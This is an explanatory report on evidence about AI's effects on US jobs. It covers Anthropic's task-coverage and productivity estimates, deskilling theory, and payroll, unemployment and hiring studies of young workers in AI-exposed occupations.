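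Microbiologists rank lower because, although Claude covers half their tasks, it doesn't cover the hands-on research with laboratory equipment that takes the most time. Anthropic also found that teachers and software developers were less affected than would be expected from task coverage alone.

Effective coverage is a better guide to where an employer could save labor, but it depends on success rates that Claude assigned to its own work. If the rates in the example above were too high and the true rates were 60% and 40%, effective coverage would be 38% instead of 52%.

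The conversations may also differ from the work done on the job. A patient asking Claude to explain a scan could be counted under interpreting diagnostic images, although a hospital could not rely on a good explanation for a patient as a diagnosis. The success rates also come from Claude.ai, so they include conversations in which a person corrected Claude along the way. Average success was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% in API traffic.

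Even if the success rates are accurate, an employer would save less time than the measure suggests, because someone usually has to find out which results are wrong. Suppose checking Claude's output takes a quarter as long as doing the task, and the worker redoes everything that fails. The job with 52% effective coverage then takes about 35% less time.

Whether that leads to fewer workers still depends on how much more work customers want at a lower price. The case for displacement is fairly strong for data entry workers, who would have few other tasks left. It is weaker for radiologists, because the measure doesn't establish that Claude can do their main tasks to a clinical standard.

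### Which tasks would remain

Anthropic also examined whether Claude covers the more skilled or the less skilled parts of each job. O\*NET does not list the education each task requires, so Appel and colleagues trained a model to predict it from the wording of the task, using government data on schooling by occupation. Legal secretaries typically have 12 years of schooling, for example, but the model assigned 17.7 years to searching for laws and court decisions, because that task resembles the work of lawyers and paralegals.

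Tasks in the Claude data required an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy. Removing the covered tasks therefore lowers the average for the remaining tasks in most occupations, an effect Anthropic called deskilling.

| Occupation | Examples of tasks Claude covers | Examples of tasks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | Following developments in a field to decide what needs revising (18.7 years); reviewing published material (16.4) | Drawing sketches (13.6); observing production and experiments (13.5) |
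| Travel agents | Planning and selling package tours (13.5); working out costs (13.4) | Printing or requesting tickets (12.0); collecting payment (11.5) |
| Property managers | Keeping sales records (12.8); comparing rents with the market (12.6) | Securing loans; negotiating with architecture firms; meeting with boards |

Teachers would lose grading, advising, grant writing and research, and would keep lecturing in person and managing a classroom.

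The exercise removes a task completely even if Claude often fails at it. The remaining tasks are those that did not appear often enough in conversations with Claude, and they are not necessarily tasks that only people can do. Travel websites already issue tickets and take payments, for example, so a travel agent left with only those tasks might have no job.

### Why losing skilled tasks can add jobs

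Deskilling can increase employment in an occupation. Autor and Thompson (2025), whose study *Expertise* inspired Anthropic's exercise, assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines haven't taken over. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify for the job, so employment can rise, but pay falls because the skill is less scarce. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, fewer people qualify for what is left, so pay rises and employment falls.

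Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite results. Accounting clerks lost the simpler part of their job and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the more expert part and kept the counting and stocking.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Typical hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
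| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay is adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations. Anthropic wrote that Autor and Thompson's framework might therefore predict lower wages and more jobs for technical writers and travel agents, and higher wages but fewer jobs for property managers, whose work would be upskilled.

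Autor and Thompson also found that occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink, whatever the skill level of those tasks. The prediction of more jobs for technical writers does not account for this result. A technical writer who loses the most demanding tasks also has less to do. More people could then qualify for the occupation while employers needed fewer of them, and the framework alone is not enough to determine which effect would be larger.

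The framework also assumes that demand for an occupation's output responds strongly to lower prices. Autor and Thompson acknowledged that employment of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because clerks became so productive that employers had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

Anthropic pointed out that schooling is an imperfect stand-in for expertise. Connecting wires to circuit breakers takes considerable expertise but little formal education, so an occupation could look deskilled by Anthropic's measure but not by Autor and Thompson's.

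Anthropic also cited contrary evidence from Webb's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019). Webb compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to find the occupations most exposed to earlier technologies. Employment and wages both fell in occupations highly exposed to software and industrial robots. In Autor and Thompson's framework, a change in required expertise moves employment and wages in opposite directions, so it cannot alone explain why both fell.

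The studies may be compatible, because Webb measured how much of an occupation's work technology could take over rather than how skilled that work was. An average across exposed occupations could also hide cases like the inventory clerks. But Webb's result is a good reason not to expect more jobs for technical writers just because Claude covers their hardest tasks.

The skill level of the lost tasks also matters for beginners. If AI takes over the simple work on which people learn a profession, fewer of them can enter it, which is close to what Amodei fears. If it takes over the hardest work, the profession may become easier to enter. Anthropic found that Claude tends to cover tasks requiring more schooling, which gives some support to a more hopeful view of entry-level work than Amodei's. Even on this view, the jobs would pay less, and entry would become easier only if employers still wanted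 as much of the work.

Employers can also redesign jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans gives the example of a hospital that introduces AI to read images. It could give its radiologists a broader role that combines consulting with physicians and overseeing the AI, or it could split those duties between two specialists. Anthropic's exercise assumes that each occupation keeps whatever tasks are left. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) showed that ignoring such changes can give an estimate of AI's effect on wages the wrong sign.

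### Bottlenecks and the productivity estimates

Anthropic's projections of US productivity growth depend on how much slow tasks limit the benefits of speeding up others. To make the projections, Appel and colleagues took the logarithm of how much faster Claude made each task, weighted it by the task's share of wages and added up the results. This gave the original estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year.

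They then multiplied each logarithmic gain by Claude's success rate. If Claude cuts a task from an hour to ten minutes but succeeds only half the time, the sixfold gain counts as about 2.4-fold. This adjustment lowered the estimate to 1.2 or 1.0 points.

Both estimates assume that output can grow even if some tasks take as long as before. In many jobs it can't. A teacher who prepares lessons in half the time still has to spend the same hours in class. Appel and colleagues represented this with a number, σ, that measures how easily the tasks in a job can replace one another. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are also done, and the slow ones become bottlenecks. If it is above 1, workers can concentrate on what AI does fastest. They combined the speed gains within each occupation as

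(Σ *w* × *g*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where *w* is a task's share of working time and *g* is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose AI makes half of an eight-hour job four times as fast. With σ at 0.5, the whole job becomes 1.6 times as fast, because four hours shrink to one and the other four stay the same. With σ at 1, it becomes twice as fast, and with σ at 1.5, about 2.2 times.

| Extra productivity growth, percentage points a year | Claude.ai | API traffic |
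|---|---|---|
| Time savings alone (σ = 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| After allowing for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tasks are complements (σ = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Tasks are complements, after allowing for failures | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Workers shift to faster tasks (σ = 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Failures matter much less when tasks are complements. Eliminating them would raise the estimate by only 0.1 points, compared with 0.6 or 0.8 when σ is 1. If bottlenecks are common, a new model may therefore have a large effect if it can do the remaining tasks, but little effect if it only does the same tasks more reliably.

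The starting figure of 1.8 points a year is also uncertain because it includes only tasks with at least 200 observations. Anthropic chose that cutoff because it reproduced the company's earlier estimate. Including every task with at least 15 observations would have raised the projection to roughly 5 points a year. Anthropic considered that increase an artifact of including so many rare tasks, but the 49% figure uses the lower threshold.

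These are projections of productivity growth, not job losses. An extra percentage point a year would raise output per hour by about 10% over a decade. The economy could then produce what it otherwise would have with almost 10% fewer hours of work, but output usually grows as well. Anthropic noted that one extra point would return US productivity growth to its pace in the late 1990s, when unemployment was falling. A few occupations where AI saves most of the working time could still have large job losses that an average doesn't show.

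Bottlenecks could also delay displacement across the whole economy. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, the tasks that AI cannot do limit what the economy gains from the tasks it can do. According to a summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), AI may bring explosive growth, but only after 75 years. A delay that long would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast for 2030.

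### When partial automation raises pay

A bottleneck can also benefit the worker responsible for it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyzes jobs in which poor work on one task lowers the value of all the others. When a machine takes over part of such a job, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do it better.

Suppose a worker has six hours for three tasks, the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the result is the three qualities multiplied together. Two hours on each gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine does one task at quality 2, the worker can spend three hours on each of the others, and the value rises to 18. If it does two tasks at that quality, the worker can spend all six hours on the last one, and the value rises to 24. If the machine does all three at quality 2, the value falls to 8, but the employer no longer needs the worker.

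This is how partial automation can raise a worker's income. Gans and Goldfarb also argued that measures that add up a job's automatable tasks overstate displacement when the tasks are complements. In the example, such a measure would rate the worker as two-thirds replaceable when the worker's contribution is most valuable.

This is the best theoretical argument for the reassuring reading of the January report, and it doesn't depend on whether people collaborate with Claude or delegate to it. Gans applied it to Amodei's remark in May about automating 90% of a job. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can give more care to strategy, and clients may pay more for that. But Gans warned that employers might need fewer lawyers. Pay can rise for those who remain while the profession shrinks, as happened with accounting clerks.

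Gans and Goldfarb found that firms may adopt several automation tools at once, even when the technology improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating the next. An occupation could then look stable, with rising pay, until employers find it worthwhile to automate its remaining tasks.

Jobs made up of only a few tasks are probably the most vulnerable. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that fitting AI into an organization is expensive, so a company has more reason to do it if it can automate a whole job. That argument applies better to data entry, where a single task takes up most of the day, than to property management.

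The benefits may also go to different people than the losses. In Gans's model of how employers redraw jobs, the most expert job can survive while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears, as in Furman's example of the research assistant.

Anthropic's workforce shows some signs of this. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck there, and that employees were building tools to track what their AI agents produced. Output per person rose, and hiring managers emphasized judgment and autonomy more. Junior technical positions fell as a share of the company's hiring, though the number of juniors hired may not have fallen.

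## What employment and hiring data show

Economists can count people with and without jobs using payroll records, benefit claims and household surveys, but not using Claude's usage data. By late 2026, economists studying these employment data had found no broad loss of US jobs to AI. Several had found that fewer young people were starting work in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they disagreed about how much of the decline AI had caused.

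### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used these records and found that, since the spread of generative AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones.

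The 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* extends the data to June 2026. It follows a fixed set of companies from January 2021, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The three economists ranked occupations by how much language models could speed up their O\*NET tasks and divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Workers over 30 showed no comparable gap.

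The change from 13% to 19% overstates how much the gap grew, because the two figures were calculated differently. The 13% came from a statistical model that compared jobs within the same company, so that a slump affecting a whole firm would not count as an effect of AI. The 19% is a simple comparison of growth rates, and by that measure the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025. Exposed jobs therefore lost about another 5% relative to the others in 11 months, while Amodei's forecast would require a loss of roughly 13% a year.

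The young workers' losses barely affect the totals. Employment across the sample grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Even within this age group, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses, and total employment fell by only 2%.

Employers reduced the number of young people in exposed jobs mostly by hiring fewer of them. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed occupations as among those in the least exposed, but hiring rates for the two groups diverged after 2022. Base pay hardly diverged, though ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

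Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at replacing knowledge learned from books than knowledge gained through practice. New graduates have mostly the former, which would explain why experienced workers in the same occupations have done better. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend on formal knowledge, but this pattern was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how many workers had degrees.

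### Testing the Index's labels against payrolls

The payroll study also provides the most direct test of whether Anthropic's distinction between automation and augmentation is related to employment. For each occupation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues took the total amount of related Claude use and the shares of it labeled automation and augmentation. They then estimated how each of the three was related to employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026, holding the other two constant.

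The table gives the difference in growth, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation above the average on each measure. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level. The later data pool three editions of the Index, including the January 2026 one, and combine Claude.ai and API traffic.

| Age | Automation, first data release | Augmentation, first data release | Automation, later data | Augmentation, later data |
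|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | **−9.8** | +1.6 | **−8.4** | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | **−3.6** | +1.0 | **−4.1** | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | **−1.8** | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | **+2.4** | −0.8 | **+2.4** |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 | **+1.4** |

Young people's employment grew much less in occupations where Claude users delegated more, and the association was weaker for older workers. This is good evidence that a high automation share is a useful warning sign.

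The results for augmentation are less reassuring than the January 2026 headlines. Augmentation was associated with slightly faster job growth among workers over 40. For the youngest group, the two estimates have opposite signs and neither differs reliably from zero. On this evidence, collaborative use may help experienced workers but offers no clear protection to people looking for a first job.

These are also comparisons between occupations, so they can show that jobs with more delegation did worse than jobs with less, but not whether an overall augmentation share of 52% is high enough to keep employment stable. The occupations whose tasks people most readily delegate, such as data entry, may have been losing young workers for other reasons.

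### How much of the gap comes from AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. To check whether something other than AI could explain the gap, they compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for other differences between them. They ran this comparison separately for companies in the data since 2018 and for a larger set in the data since 2021.

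| Adjustment | Gap at ages 22–25, companies since 2018 | Gap at ages 22–25, companies since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 (not significant) |
| All three | 8.0 (not significant) | 5.1 (not significant) |

Adjusting for education changes the estimates most, but the change can be interpreted in two ways. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, while graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. If graduates did badly for a reason unrelated to AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, the adjustment removes a false effect. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn in college, it removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as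 a range, from about 9 to 18 points in their main sample.

Employment in exposed occupations was also moving differently before ChatGPT. Among young workers, it rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office workers were better protected from the pandemic. Relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022. The remaining 17 points took it well below its 2018–2019 level, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

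A bigger difficulty is that the gap is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, it was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in exposed jobs grew faster in the survey.

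Some of this difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 responses. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and highly exposed jobs, and young people those firms did not hire may have found similar work elsewhere. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country, although the evidence for a decline in white-collar industries is stronger.

The original 13% figure has become less certain too. After the economists improved how they matched job titles to occupations, comparisons of jobs within companies still pointed to a decline among young workers, but the results varied more with the choice of sample. The simple comparison held up better, but it cannot rule out that young people in AI-exposed jobs worked for companies with other problems.

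Studies using other data have had mixed results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Census Bureau study by Tucker, which found a similar pattern by age and industry in government employment data. They also cite Hyman and colleagues, who found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring shrank considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in their payroll data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, and defined junior workers by role rather than age.

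### The argument that the decline began before ChatGPT

The most developed alternative to the AI explanation first appeared in January 2026, in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet et al., 2026). The paper estimates how likely workers in 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming unemployment benefits, using monthly claims records from January 2015 to October 2025.

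Workers in occupations exposed to AI usually have a lower risk of unemployment than other workers. That advantage shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some later quarters. The change began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the risk in the most exposed occupations leveled off after the release.

Frank and colleagues point to other changes that affected office work at about the same time. Technology companies were undoing their pandemic hiring, a tax change made software development more expensive, and the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. ChatGPT appeared to have had a large effect, but almost none of it remained when they allowed exposed occupations to react differently to interest rates.

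This is a strong objection to attributing every change since November 2022 to AI, but it explains the continued decline in the payroll data less well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap kept widening after interest rates had stabilized and begun to fall. Adjusting for interest rates changed their results little, but they acknowledge that the adjustment relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected offices.

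Benefit claims come from people who have lost jobs, so they usually exclude graduates who have never had one. If employers responded to AI by hiring fewer beginners and keeping their existing staff, Frank and colleagues' measure of unemployment could stay flat while the payroll gap grew.

They therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class, they compared its share of the most exposed jobs started in a month with its share of all jobs started that month. If a class took 5% of all new jobs but only 4% of the exposed ones, it was under-represented by 20%. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than earlier classes had at the same stage, and their shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. These classes were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a general problem for graduates.

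Graduates who go into jobs exposed to AI have usually found them faster than their classmates. Frank and colleagues found that this advantage narrowed for the classes of 2023 and 2024 but did not reverse when they counted only jobs started within the same number of months of graduation for every class. Without that limit, 2023 and 2024 graduates in exposed jobs seemed to have taken longer than their classmates to find work, which looked like a sign of harm from AI.

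They also used college syllabi to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered skills that AI can assist with. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found jobs slightly faster. The newest syllabi were from 2017, but the result does not support the idea that studying these skills has become a disadvantage.

The two teams disagree less than the title of Frank and colleagues' paper suggests. Both find that exposed workers' prospects were worsening before ChatGPT, and neither claims to have measured AI's effect. Frank and colleagues take the weaker results after adjusting for education as a sign of a problem in the graduate job market generally. The Stanford team gives more weight to the long decline since 2022 and its concentration in occupations where people delegate to AI. Data on which companies adopted AI, and when, would help resolve the disagreement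 more than another comparison of exposed occupations.

### Comparing companies that adopted AI

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger came close to such a test by comparing companies that advertised jobs implementing generative AI with companies that did not. Junior employment at the adopters began to fall relative to the other companies in 2023. But Frank and colleagues point out that junior employment across the sample had already begun to fall behind senior employment in mid-2022, and companies that hire AI specialists may also have changed their staffing for other reasons.

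Frank and colleagues cite several studies that found no such effect. In Denmark, nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that encouraged them, yet researchers linking surveys to official records found no measurable effect on earnings. In US occupations that used generative AI more, a survey linked to administrative data showed small wage gains and no fall in employment or job openings. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that job ads for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations had declined at similar rates, which does not fit the idea that AI affects beginners first.

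Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, since employers can advertise a position without filling it. Stable earnings do not rule out reduced hiring, because they describe people who have jobs. The payroll records avoid both problems, but ADP removes company names, so the Stanford team could not tell which companies had adopted AI and compared states instead. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to their labor force, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. States that adopt AI early may also have more technology companies, so this is only modest support for an effect of AI.

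### Anthropic's measure of observed exposure

In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory looked for displacement using a measure called observed exposure, which combines what AI could do with what people use Claude for at work. They give a covered task full weight if its use is fully automated and half weight if its use is augmentation, then weight tasks by the time workers spend on them. A worker who spent half the week on an automated task and a quarter on a task done collaboratively with Claude would have an observed exposure of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

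Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, and data entry workers scored 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, scored zero. The formula gives automation twice the weight of augmentation, so the scores cannot be used to test whether automation matters twice as much. Occupations with higher scores had slightly slower job growth in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections to 2034, while an older measure based only on AI's theoretical abilities did not predict slower growth.

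Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with those whose exposure score was zero. They estimated that unemployment had risen slightly among exposed workers relative to the other group since ChatGPT's release, but they could not distinguish the rise from zero.

This is evidence against a large wave of job losses. If unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers had doubled from 3% to 6%, the method should have detected it. National unemployment roughly doubled in the 2007–2009 recession. But the method could only detect differences of about one percentage point or more. Since a quarter of US workers is about 40 million people, some 400,000 additional unemployed could have gone undetected.

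In an interview in Allwork.Space's *Anthropic’s Top Economist Explains What AI’s Rapid Skills Growth Means* (2026), McCrory said the purpose was to be able to monitor widespread displacement if it occurred. He expected displacement to appear in official statistics for workers with high observed exposure, and added, "We don't see that yet."

Among people aged 22 to 25, however, the share who started a job in a highly exposed occupation each month was 14% lower, on average, after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. For example, a rate of 20 in every 1,000 would have fallen to about 17. The share who started a job in an unexposed occupation stayed at about 2% a month, and older workers showed no similar decline.

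Anthropic called this finding barely statistically significant. Young people who did not start exposed jobs might have stayed with their current employer, taken other work or gone back to school. Survey respondents also sometimes describe the same job differently from one month to the next, which can look like a job change.

According to TechInformed, a business technology site, the chart of job starts in the first published version also had the labels of the exposed and unexposed groups swapped, and Anthropic corrected it on March 8. The original chart appeared to show that hiring had slowed in jobs not exposed to AI.

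Massenkoff and McCrory used different data and a different measure of exposure from the Stanford team, so their result gives some independent support to the finding of slower hiring. The support is weaker than an unrelated study would give, because the Stanford team also used Anthropic's Index for part of its work and both studies cover the same years, when interest rates rose and technology hiring slumped.

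McCrory repeated the comparison of unemployment rates with newer data for his July 2026 essay. Lichtenberg reported that McCrory again found no deterioration among workers whose occupations include many tasks that people automate with Claude. Overall unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory argued that AI's abilities remain uneven and that Claude does not cover all the tasks in any occupation.

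Lichtenberg also quoted McCrory as saying that he did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. But McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young people in exposed occupations had softened over the past year. If that continued until July 2027 while unemployment stayed low, his prediction would come true even though AI might be keeping some people from getting their first jobs.

### Why unemployment can miss jobs that never open

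The unemployment rate counts people who have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. Many people who lose a job start looking for another, so the rate is a reasonable measure of layoffs, but it is a poor measure of reduced hiring.

Suppose employers cancel 100 junior analyst positions that new graduates would have filled. Forty of the graduates take jobs in shops and restaurants, 25 go to graduate school, 15 stop looking for a while and 20 keep searching. Only those 20 count as unemployed. Many of them have never had a job, so the survey has no previous occupation to record for them and they do not raise the unemployment rate for analysts.

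Massenkoff and McCrory examined job starts for this reason, and found that unemployment among young people in exposed occupations was flat even as fewer people entered those occupations. But job starts can overstate displacement, because they can also fall when young people prefer other work or when fewer of them leave the jobs they have, neither of which is a loss. The most convincing evidence of displacement would combine fewer entrants with signs that people wanted those jobs and ended up worse off, such as lower pay several years after graduation.

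### Junior hiring at Anthropic

Anthropic's own workforce is an extreme case of AI adoption with unusually detailed records. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) notes that researchers on the company's October 2026 study had personnel files, calendars, records of AI agents' activity and the scorecards that managers fill in after job interviews. They also interviewed 17 employees.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes findings that since early 2025 junior employees had fallen from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical staff, and from 27% to 9% of technical hires. Advertisements for junior positions had fallen especially sharply since December 2025.

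Over the same period, the company tripled in size. If its technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 21 out of every 100 employees to 42 out of 300. The hiring figures are clearer evidence of a decline. Juniors fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, so technical hiring would have had to triple for Anthropic to hire as many juniors as before. If it only doubled, Anthropic would be hiring a third fewer juniors.

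Anthropic's leaders see AI as a reason to prefer experienced hires. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes Jack Clark, who said the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before." Senior researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does some of that work.

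Wilmers and colleagues also found that individual employees' output rose when they adopted new AI tools, which is better evidence on productivity than a comparison of different employees. They could not make a similar comparison for hiring, because they could not observe Anthropic growing as fast without AI. Anthropic became famous and rich over these years, which could have attracted more senior applicants even without AI tools.

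Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, reported that outside researchers also questioned the motives behind the study and its framing at a time when Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market. A company that sells AI agents can benefit from telling investors that agents replace junior engineers. That is a reason to be careful about attributing the fall in the junior share to agents, though the fall is large enough to matter whatever its cause.

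### Interviews at 58 companies

In November 2026, Anthropic published a study of its business customers, based on 66 interviews at 58 US companies. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. In the process that Amodei and others described in 2025, these are the first two stages and come before any large layoffs.

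One company used an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query databases themselves. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries.

Contractors seem to have lost work sooner than employees. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, counts nine companies that cut outsourced software development, customer service, legal or other work. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) reports that offshore contractors were especially affected. US payroll data would not record a customer service worker in Manila who lost a contract, so the statistics above may miss some of the displacement American companies cause.

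The interviews explain better than usage data why companies changed their plans, because managers could describe what they would have done without AI. Those descriptions are still guesses, however. One startup said it would have needed four times as many employees without AI, but it might instead have grown more slowly or never started some of the work.

The proportions also do not apply to American companies in general. Faisal notes that Anthropic chose the companies for variety, not to be representative. All of them use Claude, and people who have paid for a product may be inclined to tell its maker that it works. Also, if a company wins business from a rival without adding staff, the jobs may disappear at the rival, and Anthropic did not seek out such rivals to interview.

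### Layoff counts and the national figures

Hiring in the US has been weak, but unemployment has not been high. According to Lichtenberg, the Federal Reserve associates an unemployment rate like June's 4.2% with full employment. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring rates in ADP's records had fallen since 2022 at all ages and all levels of exposure to AI, and that separation rates had fallen too.

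When companies hire and fire few people, young workers struggle even without AI, because they need to be hired, while older workers mostly need to keep their jobs. This could explain part of the slow growth in young people's employment, but it does not easily explain why young workers in AI-exposed occupations have fallen behind others their age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, where exposed and unexposed workers differ less in how much they depend on new hiring.

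Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted 54,836 cuts in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, or 5% of all cuts announced that year. Even if everyone who lost one of those jobs were still out of work, they would make up only about 0.03% of the US labor force. In February 2026, employers attributed roughly 10% of announced cuts to AI, though a single month can be unusual.

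The reasons employers give for layoffs are weak evidence of the actual causes. Frank and colleagues describe "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for job cuts made because of poor results or excessive hiring during the pandemic. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it is short of money. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering staff or customers.

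A count of announced layoffs also leaves out reduced hiring, the main way companies say they are responding to AI, because companies can cancel plans to hire without announcing it. Of the 58 companies that Anthropic interviewed, about 39 were hiring less because of AI, but only two described a job loss that such a count could include.
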